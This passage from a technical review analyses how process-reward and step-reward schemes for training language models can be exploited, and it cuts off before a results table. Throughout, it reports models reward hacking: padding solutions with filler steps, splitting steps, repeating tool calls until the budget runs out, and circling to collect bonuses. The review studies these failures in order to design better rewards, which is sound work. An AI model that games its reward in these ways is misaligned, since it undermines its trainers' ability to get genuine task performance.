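In practice nobody has the optimal policy, so researchers substitute a trained model. *From r to Q* proves that any language model is optimal for *some* token reward, and that the model's log-ratios are one such reward. The paper uses this result to interpret direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. DPO compares the summed log-ratios of the two responses, and V(prompt) cancels because both start from the same prompt.

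The log-ratios of such a model can point to individual mistakes. In one example, researchers altered a summary of a Reddit post about a job offer, changing the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and the entry-level position to a management one. The DPO model's token rewards singled out both errors, although the model was trained only on ratings of complete summaries. This qualitative example does not show how often the method works.

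In a second experiment, the researchers optimised the learned preferences more strongly by using beam search, which keeps several promising partial texts at each step, to find likely summaries under DPO models. With GPT-4 as the judge, five beams raised the win rate against the preferred summaries by 10 to 15 per cent over a single beam. With more than five, the summaries became much longer and won less often. The researchers interpret this as over-optimisation of a flawed learned reward.

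### Log-ratios from a separately trained model

*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) showed how to get such token rewards from outcome labels alone. One version of the method sums α log(π_φ/π_ref) over the tokens of a solution, where π_φ is the model in training and α is a fixed coefficient. It converts the sum into a probability and fits that probability to the label "correct" or "incorrect". The token terms then serve as process rewards. The training data consisted of 33,000 mathematics instructions with eight solutions each, and adding step-level data brought no further improvement.

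PRIME (Cui et al., 2025) uses these rewards in reinforcement learning. According to an updated version of the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), PRIME samples several responses per prompt and combines the log-ratio rewards with the outcome reward. It also keeps updating π_φ with outcome labels for new responses.

At any moment of training, the total step reward for a response is

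B(y) = α log(π_φ(y) / π_ref(y)).

This is the outcome reward that π_φ implies, and it generally differs between responses. If it were the same for every response, π_φ would be a fixed multiple of π_ref. Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so the multiple would have to be 1 and the reward would be zero everywhere. Log-ratio step rewards therefore satisfy the constant-total condition only when π_φ is identical to π_ref, and then they provide no signal.

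Inserting B into the formula for the regularised optimum gives

π′(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × (π_φ(y) / π_ref(y))^(α/β) × exp(R(y)/β).

If α equals β, the reference model cancels and π_φ replaces it. The step rewards then pull the policy towards π_φ, and the outcome reward shifts it from π_φ towards correct answers. If α is larger than β, the optimum overshoots π_φ by amplifying its differences from the reference model.

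In the ticket example, suppose π_φ gives A 45 per cent of the time, B 50 per cent and C 5 per cent. Training has made the wrong answer, C, less likely, but it has also made the restatement in B more likely, perhaps because restatements were common in correct training solutions. With α = β = 0.5, adding the log-ratios as step rewards lowers the optimal policy's share of C from 5.5 to 0.7 per cent, but it also raises the share of B from 27 to 52 per cent and lowers that of A from 67.5 to 47 per cent.

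Ideally, B would take one value for all correct responses and a lower one for all wrong ones, so that it only widened the gap the outcome reward already creates. Training on complete responses encourages this pattern but doesn't ensure it for new text. Small errors also accumulate over a long response. At α = 0.05, an average log-ratio that is too high by 0.02 per token adds 1 to the total over a thousand tokens, as much as the outcome reward itself.

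*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* also gives a reason for caution about moving towards π_φ. In its experiments, models that were good at choosing the best of several sampled solutions did not get better at solving problems themselves, and only the variant that was worst at choosing did. Leaving out the reference model did not reduce accuracy in choosing solutions in the same experiments. In reinforcement learning, however, leaving it out would make each token's reward α log π_φ, which is never positive, so extra tokens could only lower the total.

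### References that move during training

*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) computes log-ratios against the policy from the previous update instead of a fixed reference model. It proves that its training objective corresponds to a preference model in which the step rewards of a trajectory add up to its score. This justifies reading the log-ratios as step rewards, but it doesn't show that adding them to the outcome reward preserves the optimum, because the scores still differ between trajectories.

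A KL penalty also protects less when its reference moves. Zhang uses the policy that generated the data as the reference, so each round has the optimum derived above, with the latest data-generating policy in place of π_ref. If every round reaches its optimum and the next starts from there, a constant difference of 0.2 in total step reward at β = 0.1 multiplies the odds by 7.4 after one round and by about 22,000 after five. The penalty limits the change in each round but not the accumulated change, so over many rounds the policy approaches the unpenalized optimum for R + B.

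In *Self-Guided Process Reward Optimization with Redefined Step-wise Advantage for Process Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liang and colleagues (2025) drop the separate model and use the log-ratio between the current policy and a fixed reference model as the step reward. They argue that the current policy is the best available approximation of the optimal policy. But the theorem they rely on proves only that the policy is optimal for some reward, which need not be the reward for correct answers.

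Their step reward is also the KL penalty with the opposite sign. The average of β log(π/π_ref) over the policy's own responses is β times the KL divergence, which a penalty subtracts and this method adds. A policy that maximized the total reward directly would always give the single response with the highest R(y) − β log π_ref(y), which favours text that is very unlikely under the reference model. The actual algorithm does not maximize this directly. It compares the log-ratios accumulated so far across responses at the same position, and does not credit a token with later log-ratios. It still tends to reinforce tokens that earlier training has made more likely, whether or not they helped.

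In Wu and colleagues' experiments, the method reached 12.9 per cent higher test accuracy than GRPO, with shorter responses and a more varied policy. The literal objective would favour the opposite, so the outcome reward and the comparison by position appear to matter a great deal.

### Training a value for every prefix

PRIME's reward model learns only from the total reward over a complete response. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (Gao, Chen et al., 2026) points out that many ways of dividing this total among the tokens fit the labels equally well. How the total is divided does not affect the optimum, which depends only on the totals, but it does affect which tokens training reinforces. If the log-ratios are high for formatting that often accompanies correct answers, training may reinforce the formatting instead of the reasoning.

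Gao and colleagues therefore train a score for every prefix (partial response). The score is the sum of the log-ratios so far, divided by the number of tokens. Training pushes it above a positive margin if the sampled response was correct and below the corresponding negative margin if it was not. All prefixes of a response get the same label, so a flawed prefix can get a positive label when the model later recovers. Over many samples, however, the score should reflect how often such prefixes lead to success.

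For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues use the change in the undivided sum from one prefix to the next. This change is again a token's log-ratio, so the step rewards still add up to the response's implied outcome reward. The sum at the end of a response is neither zero nor constant across responses. Dividing by length during training also affects the totals. If correct responses of 500 and 1,000 tokens both reach an average score of 0.02 per token, their totals are 10 and 20, so the longer one receives more reward. Standardising the values before computing the differences, as Gao and colleagues do, changes the scale of this gap but does not remove it. They describe the result as a local shaping signal and keep the outcome reward alongside it.

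The method was better than the earlier log-ratio model at finding errors. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can locate the mistake in a written solution, the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reached an average F₁ score (which combines precision and recall) of 39.1, compared with 25.4 for the earlier model. The gap was much smaller for choosing among complete solutions, at 28.1 against 25.1 per cent accuracy, and it nearly vanished with the 8-billion-parameter model. This fits the diagnosis that training on complete responses can get total rewards roughly right but divide them wrongly within each response.

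The effect carried over to reinforcement learning. The figures below are average accuracies on five sets of mathematics problems:

| Training method | Qwen3, 0.6 billion | Qwen3, 8 billion | Llama 3.2, 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with the outcome reward only | 14.5 | 33.5 | 9.8 |
| PRIME | 15.2 | 34.4 | 9.2 |
| Wu and colleagues' method | 15.3 | 35.3 | 8.6 |
| GRPO with prefix values | 16.3 | 36.3 | 9.9 |
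| Prefix values, also applied to likely unsampled tokens | 16.7 | 37.7 | 10.3 |

When the earlier log-ratio model replaced the prefix values, GRPO scored 13.3 on the smallest model, below training with the outcome reward alone. On the Llama model, PRIME and Wu and colleagues' method also did worse than outcome-only training. The gains from prefix values show that better-placed step rewards can improve a policy within a limited training run, even though their totals do not meet the condition for preserving the optimum.

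## The finding of 2024 that summed step scores reward padding, and its first repairs

Log-ratio rewards can be negative, so an extra token can either raise or lower the total. A PRM score is usually a probability, which is never negative. If a trainer adds up such scores, every extra step raises the total, even if the step contributes nothing. This is why C, the wrong answer, had the highest total in the ticket example, with 5.4 against 5.2 for B and 2.8 for A.

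### Why padding and splitting pay

Suppose the trainer multiplies each PRM score by a weight w and adds it to the outcome reward. If the model inserts m needless steps that score q each and still gives the same answer, the outcome reward stays the same and the total rises by

w × m × q.

This is positive for any q above zero, so filler raises the sum even if the PRM gives it a score of 0.1, which means "probably wrong".

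Splitting a step raises the total for a similar reason. Suppose a step has probability p of being correct, and the model splits it into j parts. The step is correct only if every part is, so the probabilities of the parts, each given the parts before it, multiply to p. None of them can be smaller than p, so the split adds at least w(j − 1)p. A step scored 0.9, split into three equal parts, becomes three steps scored about 0.965 each, and its contribution rises from 0.9 to 2.9. If A split both of its steps this way, its total would be about 6.8, overtaking C. The order of the three responses therefore depends on how finely each one is split, even with a perfectly calibrated PRM.

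Reducing w only delays the problem. Response A has a total of 1 + 1.8w. A wrong response made of steps that score 0.9 overtakes it at the following lengths:

| Weight w | Steps a wrong response needs to beat A |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 14 |
| 0.01 | 114 |
| 0.001 | 1,114 |

If length is unlimited, no positive weight on the step scores keeps every correct response above every wrong one. With a limit of N steps, a weight below 1/N does. But at N = 200, such a weight makes the difference between a step scored 0.9 and one scored 0.2 worth less than 0.0035, and the longest correct response still gets the highest total reward.

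*ViStep-RL* (2026), which trains agents that work with images, proves a version of this for progress scores. If the trainer rewards the *level* of the score at every step instead of the *change* in it, an agent can gather all the evidence, never answer, and still outscore a successful run. When a quarter of the progress score is reserved for the answer, this can happen in any run longer than two steps. Summing PRM scores also rewards the level at every step.

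### The experiment with Qwen2

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, showed that language models quickly find this loophole. They used PPO to train a small model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, on mathematics questions and tested it on the MATH benchmark. They also initialized the PRM from this model. To label the PRM's training data, they had a larger model continue each partial solution eight times, and counted the latest step as correct if any attempt reached the right answer. A harmless restatement easily passes this test, because a solution that could reach the right answer before the restatement can still reach it afterward.

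Adding PRM scores to the outcome reward made responses much longer and sharply increased the number of steps. In one example, the model had to find the tenth term of a sequence. Its first steps were "Understand pattern", "Find known numbers" and "Establish formula", which the PRM scored at 0.96 to 0.98 although they contained no mathematics. Later steps consisted of an emoji or a single word such as "ready" or "nothing". The PRM gave these low scores, between 0.12 and 0.20, but they still added to the total reward, which reached 146.42.

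The trainer's weights were 1 for the PRM scores and 5 for a correct answer. Six restatements scored 0.9 each therefore added more reward than a correct answer, as did 39 filler steps scored 0.13 each. The KL penalty's coefficient was 0.1, so by the odds formula for that penalty, adding one step scored 0.9 makes a response about 8,100 times as likely as the same response without it, before counting how unlikely the extra text is under the reference model. For a filler step scored 0.13, the factor is 3.7.

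| Reward during training | Greedy accuracy on MATH | Accuracy when sampling |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.90 | 16.79 |
| Outcome reward only | 30.58 | 27.05 |
| With an outcome reward model | 30.57 | 27.12 |
| With summed PRM scores, after 1 epoch | 11.16 | 14.68 |
| With normalised PRM scores, after 2 epochs | 29.66 | 27.14 |
| With normalised PRM scores, after 5 epochs | 12.36 | 12.84 |
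| With Clip | 30.30 | 28.40 |
| With Delta | 30.68 | 27.96 |
| With Clip and Delta | 31.44 | 28.20 |

Greedy accuracy is accuracy when the model always picks its most likely next token. An epoch is one pass through the training questions, and rows that don't name an epoch show results after five. The 11.16 figure is from the first epoch because accuracy fell further afterwards, so the table understates the damage. Normalising the scores delayed the collapse until the third epoch, so a run stopped after two would have looked almost as good as training on outcomes alone.

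The outcome reward model, a learned model that predicts whether the answer is correct, neither helped nor hurt. It gives each response one bounded score, so the model being trained could not collect it repeatedly, and it added little when the trainer could already check the answers.

A likely reason accuracy fell is that the total reward varied far more with the number of steps than with correctness, so most of the training signal concerned length. The incentive to pad doesn't explain the drop by itself, because a model that could write anything would collect both rewards by padding its solution and answering correctly.

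Gao, Xu and colleagues also tested the rewards without training. They lengthened finished solutions by appending nonsense steps such as "Step done", by repeating a step from the middle, or by repeating the last sentence. The first two kinds of padding gave solutions far higher summed PRM scores than the originals. Subtracting a constant penalty for each step did not fix this, because filler that scores above the penalty still raises the total. A penalty high enough to deter filler scored 0.9 would also make most genuine steps lower the total. Dividing the sum by the number of steps also failed when the last sentence was repeated often enough.

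### Clip and Delta

The paper proposed two repairs. The first, Clip, subtracts a threshold η from each score p_k and then replaces any positive result with zero:

b_k = min(p_k − η, 0).

Every step reward is now zero or negative, so padding cannot raise the total. The total is zero if all steps reach the threshold and lower otherwise. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes Clip as capping the process reward at a threshold, but the cap prevents padding only if the threshold is then subtracted. If every step in the ticket example earned at most 0.5 with no subtraction, the totals including the outcome would be 2 for A, 3.5 for B and 3 for C, so padding would still raise the total.

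The second repair, Delta, subtracts the score of the following step. In a response with K steps, the step rewards are

- b_k = p_k − p_{k+1} for k below K − 1,
- b_{K−1} = p_{K−1},
- b_K = 0.

The last step gets no step reward because the outcome reward already evaluates it. If there are at least two steps, the sum telescopes to p₁, the score of the first step. The trainer can also apply Clip before Delta, which makes the sum min(p₁ − η, 0).

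The ticket example gives these totals, including the outcome reward, with η = 0.85:

| Step rewards | A, correct | B, correct and padded | C, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed PRM scores | 2.8 | 5.2 | 5.4 |
| Clip | 1 | 0.85 | 0 |
| Delta | 1.9 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Clip, then Delta | 1 | 1 | 0 |

All three repaired rewards rank the wrong answer last, and Clip also penalizes B for its restatements. But none meets the constant-total condition in general.

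Under Clip, the total depends on how many steps fall below the threshold and by how much. It has an upper limit but no lower one. A correct solution of 30 steps that each fall 0.05 short loses 1.5, more than an outcome reward of 1, so a short wrong guess could beat it. The optimum is certain to stay correct if some correct response loses less than 1 in total. Splitting a step can also still raise the total. A doubtful step scored 0.6 loses 0.25 at η = 0.85, but if the model splits it into four equal parts, each scores about 0.88 and loses nothing.

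Under Delta, the total step reward lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on the first step. A first step that restates the question can score close to 1, while a one-step answer gets 0. With the paper's weights, this cannot give a wrong answer a higher reward than a correct one. But it can greatly shift the odds between two correct answers under a KL penalty. With a coefficient of 0.1, a first step scored 0.98 is favoured over one scored 0.6 by a factor of about 45.

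### What Delta does to the decision to stop

Delta's bounded total doesn't rule out an incentive to pad, because policy gradient algorithms usually credit each step only with the rewards from that step onwards. This method assumes that a step cannot affect earlier rewards, but Delta's reward for step k − 1 contains −p_k, which isn't known until the model has written step k.

An appendix to the paper works out the resulting credit. With weight α on the PRM scores and R for the outcome reward, the rewards from step k onwards telescope to

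- αp_k + R if another step follows,
- R if step k is the last.

Gao, Xu and colleagues present it as an advantage that the credit for a step doesn't depend on the scores of later steps. But the formula also gives the model an incentive to continue. Suppose the model has written A's second step, which scores 0.9. With the paper's weights, that step gets a credit of 5 if the response ends there, and 5.9 if a restatement follows and the answer stays correct. The same incentive applies at the restatement, which scores 0.8 and gets a credit of 5.8 if yet another step follows. The total reward doesn't rise, because an equal amount is deducted from the step before, but a deduction there can't discourage the later decision to continue.

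Each update therefore favours continuing unless doing so lowers the chance of a correct answer by more than p_k/5, or 18 percentage points for a step scored 0.9. Delta still limits this incentive, because under summed scores the credit for A's second step would grow with every later restatement. Training with Delta stayed stable for five epochs, and at these weights the remaining incentive did not visibly reduce accuracy.

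Applying Clip first reverses the incentive to continue. The clipped scores are never positive, so a step followed by more text gets a credit of R minus a possible deduction, while a final step gets R. A doubtful step therefore incurs no deduction if the response ends with it, which slightly favours answering at once over checking that step.

Ordinary potential-based shaping does not let the PRM influence which step the model prefers, and it creates no incentive to continue. With the PRM score as the potential, set to zero at the end, the reward for step k is p_k − p_{k−1}. The rewards from step k onwards add up to R − p_{k−1}, and p_{k−1} does not depend on what the model writes next. Delta also uses differences between neighbouring scores, but it subtracts them in the opposite order, which produces both effects and means that Delta is not potential-based shaping with the PRM score as its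 potential.

The accuracy figures do not distinguish these mechanisms. MATH has 5,000 test problems, so each figure has a sampling error of about 0.65 percentage points. Delta's lead of 0.10 points over outcome-only training is therefore no evidence of a benefit, and the lead of 0.86 points for Clip and Delta together is only suggestive. Results on other models support a small benefit. Across six models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, Clip and Delta together improved greedy accuracy on MATH over outcome-only training in five cases, by at most 0.86 points. Accuracy with sampled answers improved in all six, by 0.4 to 1.8 points. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence of the failure than of a gain from the repaired rewards.

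### Later cases in reasoning models

*Linking Process to Outcome* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2025) reports the same divergence in models trained on learned rewards without answer checking, where rewards kept rising while accuracy fell. The paper's reward model estimates the probability h that a step makes the solution unrecoverable, given that all earlier steps were sound. The step reward is log(1 − h). The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so, as with Clip, padding cannot raise the total.

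They derive this reward from potential-based shaping and cite its guarantee, but the terminal potential is the logarithm of the estimated probability that the response is correct, which differs between responses. The step rewards therefore replace the outcome reward with an estimate of it, and how good the optimal policy is depends on how accurate that estimate is.

Splitting has also appeared in training. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, found that models broke simple operations into too many sub-steps when 40 per cent of the reward was the share of steps judged correct. Under a rule that divided step rewards by the number of steps, models put the whole solution into a single step. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) cites several other studies in which models wrote many correct but unnecessary steps, or extremely few steps,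 without becoming more accurate.

A bounded bonus does not always prevent repetition. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to compare two answers and write critiques of them. A correct verdict earned an additional fixed bonus if a judge found that the critiques resembled those of a human. When training ran long, the models repeated identical critiques, their responses became excessively long, and the process reward rose while the outcome reward fell. Repetition could not multiply the bonus, but it apparently made the judge more likely to grant it. The researchers therefore instructed the judge to check for repeated arguments first.

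Their earlier attempt measured recall, the share of the human's points that the model also made. Like a sum of positive scores, recall never falls when the model adds something, and the models learned to produce too many critiques.

### Repeated bonuses and tool calls in agents

Agents that use tools can pad their work with actions instead of sentences. *One Policy Is Enough* (2026) measured this in a model trained to answer chemistry questions with tools. One version of the reward counted how many of the necessary tool calls the model made and did not penalize unnecessary ones. After 100 training steps, the model averaged 18.33 calls per question, although only 3.15 were needed on average. Half of the calls repeated a tool already used, and in 97 per cent of episodes the model used up its call budget without answering. When the reward also depended on the share of calls that were necessary,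 the model's average came within 0.1 calls of the number needed, and it always finished.

*Synthesize and Reward* (2026) addresses the same weakness by penalizing excess calls. It allows some slack, so a task that needs four calls can take six before the penalty begins. Such a penalty requires a reference solution that shows how many calls are needed.

Rewards written by language models have also led a learner to circle, as in the earlier bicycle example. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, a language model designed rewards for a learner that had to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. One of its reward functions gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward. The learner walked in circles and reached the goal in about 5 per cent of episodes.

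*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical advice on training, warns of the same outcome in web tasks. If filling in a field earns its own reward, a model can keep filling in fields and never submit the form.

### Bonuses for kinds of action

A bonus for a type of action that usually accompanies good work can also change the optimal policy. *HarnessMDP* proves this with a one-step example in which an agent can either submit its work, which gives a task reward of 1, or check it, which fails the task and gives a task reward of 0. If the bonus for checking is above 1, the optimal policy is to check the work and fail the task.

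In the example, the bonus must be large to change the optimum because checking ends the task. If the agent could check and then submit, any positive bonus would change it. With a bonus of 0.01 and a limit of 20 actions, the best policy checks 19 times before submitting and earns 1.19. Its work is still correct, but the checks contribute nothing to it.

The same paper's experiments suggest that the amount of checking is a poor target. Forcing a check before every submission changed accuracy by −2.3 to +0.3 percentage points across eight settings. A controller that learned from task results alone checked in only 6 to 18 per cent of runs but gained 10 points on coding tasks, where forced checking gained nothing.

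Some trainers give the bonus only if the answer is correct, but this still rewards unnecessary actions. In *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026), models could use a tool to zoom in on part of an image, and correct answers that used it received an extra reward of 0.1. In Qwen2.5-VL, the bonus increased both the tool calls that corrected mistakes and those that spoiled answers the model would otherwise have got right.

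The bonus can favour harmful tool calls. If the model is right with probability 0.90 without the tool and 0.82 with it, using the tool has an expected reward of 1.1 × 0.82 = 0.902, slightly more than the 0.90 expected without it. This happens even though every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one. *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026) found that a similar conditional bonus quickly increased tool use, but that raising tool use to 100 per cent improved accuracy only marginally.

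### Milestones

A milestone bonus rewards a subgoal, such as finding the right file. Granting the bonus only once prevents an agent from looping to collect it, but the bonus can still favour a worse plan. Suppose one plan succeeds 80 per cent of the time and another, which passes a milestone worth 0.2, succeeds 70 per cent of the time. With a task reward of 1, the second plan has an expected reward of 0.9, against 0.8 for the first. If every successful run had to pass the milestone, this comparison could not arise, though failing runs would still collect the bonus.

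Paying for a milestone over several actions can bring length back in. In *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026), every action leading to a completed milestone receives a reward, and the reward shrinks by a factor γ for each action further from completion. The paper intends this to encourage efficiency, since actions close to the milestone earn most. But the rewards for a segment of n actions add up to

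R_ms(1 + γ + … + γⁿ⁻¹),

where R_ms is the milestone reward. At γ = 0.9, a segment with one action earns R_ms, one with five earns 4.1 times as much and one with twenty earns 8.8 times as much. The total favours slow progress, up to a limit of ten times R_ms. The method compares segments that reached the same milestone, so the effect on training depends on which returns enter that comparison.

### How agent trainers adapted the repairs

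Several methods from 2026 use the same ideas as Clip and Delta. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) describes how a coding agent required to attempt a fix several times could comply by running the same test command repeatedly. It therefore adds a reward of −1 for repetitive or empty tool calls and 0 for all others. Like Clip, this reward can discourage a step but never encourage an extra one.

*LocalAgent* (2026) notes that simply adding rewards for tool use lets a model collect them while answering wrongly, and it limits how much a wrong answer can earn this way. *LexiHorizon* (2026) gives a search agent a bonus that grows with each tool call, up to 30 calls, but multiplies the bonus by the reward for the answer, so a wrong answer earns none. Before any penalty for repetition, a fully correct answer earns 1.035 with 30 calls and 0.9045 with one. The bonus deliberately favours more searching because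 an agent is expected to need several attempts to find the right keywords.

*SWE-MILE* (2026) rewards changes in a potential that measures progress on software tasks. The potential depends on which relevant files the agent has opened and which tests pass. Opening the same file again earns nothing, and an agent that breaks a working function loses reward before it can earn any by repairing it. The paper concludes that potential differences prevent reward hacking, which is true for loops like these. But the final potential still counts toward the total reward, so one unsuccessful run can score higher than another by opening more of the relevant files.

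For tasks that require writing a whole repository, *SWE-MILE* also limits each change in the test score and penalizes losses more than it rewards gains. The limits stop the rewards from telescoping. If gains above some limit add no reward, an agent that repairs ten tests in one step can receive less reward than one that repairs them one at a time, so the rewards again favor splitting the work.

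## Minimum, average and other ways of combining step scores

Clip and Delta change the individual PRM scores and then add them up. A trainer can instead combine a response's scores into the total step reward B(y) with another rule, such as taking their average or minimum. Under every such rule, some ways of rewriting a solution increase B(y), and simple algebra shows which ones.

### The ticket example under five rules

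For a response with step scores p₁ to p_K, the table gives the total step reward under the plain sum and four alternatives. The per-step penalty subtracts a constant c, here 0.85, from each score before adding them.

| Rule | A, correct | B, correct and padded | C, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 1.8 | 4.2 | 5.4 |
| Sum with a per-step penalty | 0.10 | −0.05 | 0.30 |
| Average | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
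| Minimum | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Product | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.53 |

With an added outcome reward of 1 for a correct answer, every rule except the plain sum ranks A first and C last. The average, the minimum and the product always lie between 0 and 1, so the optimal response is correct at any length, apart from a possible tie at exactly 1. The per-step penalty doesn't guarantee this, because each of C's steps still adds 0.05, and a wrong response with 23 such steps would overtake A.

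The rankings are worse without the outcome reward. The average and the minimum rate A and C equally, and all four alternatives rank C above B, which is correct but padded. No combining rule can detect C's misreading, because the step scores don't reflect it.

### Padding

Suppose the model adds m filler steps that score q each to a solution with K steps and an average score of a. The average changes by

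m(q − a) / (K + m),

which is positive whenever the filler scores above the current average. A solution with one sound step scored 0.9 and one flawed step scored 0.3 has an average of 0.6. Three added steps at 0.9 raise this to 0.78, and 58 of them raise it to 0.89, although the flawed step is still there. In response B, the restatements lowered the average because A's steps already scored higher than they did. Averaging thus rewards padding mainly in solutions that have a weak step to dilute.

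The same dilution appears when researchers use averages to rank models. In *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026), a benchmark for mathematical reasoning, the lowest-ranked model scored about 23 per cent below the top model when a PRM averaged its step scores, and about 52 per cent below it on a stricter measure that penalises the first error.

Filler steps cannot raise the minimum, and they lower it only if they score below the weakest step. The product shrinks with every step that scores below 1, which deters padding but also penalises solutions that need many steps. Thirty steps that each score 0.98 have a product of 0.55, about the same as two doubtful steps that each score 0.74.

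The geometric mean, which is the K-th root of the product, removes this bias against length but again rewards padding. Adding three steps scored 0.9 to the flawed solution raises its geometric mean from 0.52 to 0.72.

A constant per-step penalty c still does not deter filler that scores above c. Gao, Xu and colleagues describe their penalty as constant, but their printed formula multiplies it by the step number. Under that formula, with c = 0.05, filler scored 0.8 no longer raises the total from the sixteenth step onward. However, a flawless 40-step proof with every step scored 1 would total −1.

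*ProRL* (2026), a method for training recommendation systems, sets the penalty to the average step reward under the current policy, so an average step adds nothing and length alone brings no expected gain. A model can still gain by choosing to add kinds of steps that score above average, at least until it writes so many of them that the average rises to match their score.

### Splitting, merging and stopping early

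Assume again that the PRM is well calibrated, so that the scores of a step's parts multiply to the score of the whole step. The product of all scores is then the same however the model divides its solution into steps.

Splitting the step that scored 0.3 into four equally doubtful parts gives each part a score of about 0.74, which raises the solution's minimum to about 0.74. If the whole error is in one part, that part still scores 0.3 and the minimum stays the same. The average of the flawed solution rises in both cases, from 0.6 to 0.77 if the doubt is spread evenly and to 0.84 if one part scores 0.3 and the other three score 1.

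A per-step penalty c below 1 does not prevent splitting either. If a step scored p is split into j equal parts, each part scores p^(1/j) and together they earn j(p^(1/j) − c). As j grows, the score of each part approaches 1, so each further part adds nearly 1 − c to the total.

Merging two steps that score x and y replaces them with one that scores xy. This can't raise the minimum, but it raises the average if

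a > x + y − xy.

The condition holds when an otherwise strong solution has two weak steps. Four steps scored 0.9 and two scored 0.3 have an average of 0.70. Merging the two weak steps into one step scored 0.09, their product, raises the average to 0.74, because the solution now has one weak step out of five instead of two out of six.

The main weakness of the minimum and the product is that they can reward stopping early, because leaving out steps can't lower either one. If the model stops after the first step of the flawed solution, the minimum rises from 0.3 to 0.9 and the product from 0.27 to 0.9. The product of no scores is 1 by convention, which is the highest possible value.

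An outcome reward doesn't always outweigh the minimum's incentive to stop early while the model is still unsure of the answer. Suppose one more step would raise the chance of a correct answer from 40 to 60 per cent but lower the minimum step score from 0.9 to 0.6. With an outcome reward of 1 and a weight of 1 on the minimum, writing the step gains 0.2 and loses 0.3, so answering immediately has the higher expected reward.

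### From choosing solutions to training on them

Researchers first used these rules to pick the best of many sampled solutions, where the model that wrote the solutions doesn't learn from the scores and so can't exploit the rule. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) compared the product and the minimum for choosing among 1,860 solutions per problem and found little difference. It used the product, though it noted that this rule is slightly biased against solutions with more steps.

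*StrictPRMBench* (Zheng, 2026) measured how unstable such choices are. For each problem, Zheng took 32 solutions, deleted one step from one of them, rescored it, and checked whether the rule now picked a different solution. In all 14 comparisons (seven scoring models on two sets of problems), the selected solution changed more often under the product than under the geometric mean. The average difference was 9.6 percentage points, and 11 of the differences were statistically significant. This fits the algebra, since deleting a step removes a factor below 1 from the product. The instability did not noticeably reduce accuracy, however. With a Qwen PRM and unedited solutions, both rules chose a correct answer for 447 of 500 problems on one set, and for 372 and 369 of 500 on the other.

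The best way to combine step scores also depends on what they estimate. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) points out that some PRMs estimate the chance of eventually reaching the right answer, not the correctness of the current step. Multiplying such estimates makes little sense because they depend on one another, and a low early estimate may be out of date by the end. For these PRMs, selecting solutions by their last score gave better results than using the product or the minimum.

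Pan, Lialin and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to train on combined scores in *Let's Reinforce Step by Step*. They used PPO on a model with 1.3 billion parameters and gave the whole combined score at the last token. Training on the average or the minimum lowered accuracy. The maximum gave the best result on GSM8K, a set of simple word problems, but lowered accuracy on the harder MATH problems. In principle, the maximum is very easy to exploit, because one safe restatement can determine the reward for the whole response. The experiment is weak evidence about the combining rules themselves, because the model was small and the runs used different learning rates and batch sizes.

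*Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers* (Fan, Pu and colleagues, 2026) compares two training runs that differed only in whether the reward was the average or the minimum of the step scores. Both runs trained Llama-3.1-8B on multiple-choice medical questions without using the correct answers, so a medical PRM provided the only reward.

With the minimum, accuracy rose 8.5 percentage points above the starting model while the reward levelled off at about 0.73 to 0.75. With the average, the reward approached 1.0 while accuracy ended up 0.9 points below the starting model. Fan and colleagues explain that good steps diluted the bad ones. They also argue that the minimum can improve only when the weakest step improves, but leaving that step out or splitting it would also raise the minimum. Their method guards against one version of this by giving zero reward to a response without a readable answer, because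 the PRM might otherwise give high scores to reasoning that never reaches one.

### PURE and the minimum as a return

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, go further and use the minimum to decide how much credit each step receives. Their method is called PURE. If step w has the lowest score, the return credited to step t is

G_t = min(p_t, …, p_K) if t ≤ w, and G_t = 0 if t > w.

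Under the minimum, the steps before the weakest one share its score because they led to it, and the steps after it get zero. For example, the flawed solution with three filler steps has step scores of 0.9, 0.3, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9. Under the plain sum, the returns are 3.9, 3.0, 2.7, 1.8 and 0.9, so even the flawed step gets 3.0. Under the minimum, the returns are 0.3, 0.3, 0, 0 and 0.

Training software normally computes returns by adding rewards. To keep it that way, Cheng and colleagues transform the scores first:

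p_k* = p_k × exp(−p_k/T) / [exp(−p₁/T) + … + exp(−p_K/T)].

The fraction is a softmax weight. These weights are positive, add up to 1, and are largest for the lowest score. As the temperature T approaches zero, the lowest-scoring step keeps its full score and all others drop to zero, so ordinary sums of the weighted scores reproduce the formula for G_t.

In practice they set the temperature T to 0.1, which makes the total a weighted average close to the minimum. Padding therefore still raises the total slightly. The flawed solution's total rises from 0.301 to 0.306 with three filler steps scored 0.9, and to about 0.42 with a hundred. A lower temperature would shrink this gain, but in a test on Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy was 42.8 per cent at temperatures of both 0.01 and 1, compared with 45.6 per cent at 0.1.

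The difference between the two rules showed up early in training. With the plain sum, training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at about step 25, whether or not the outcome reward was included. By step 80, average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems had dropped to around 30 per cent, well below the starting model's 39.5. The runs with the minimum stayed stable for more than 200 steps. The table shows the average accuracy of the best saved version from each run:

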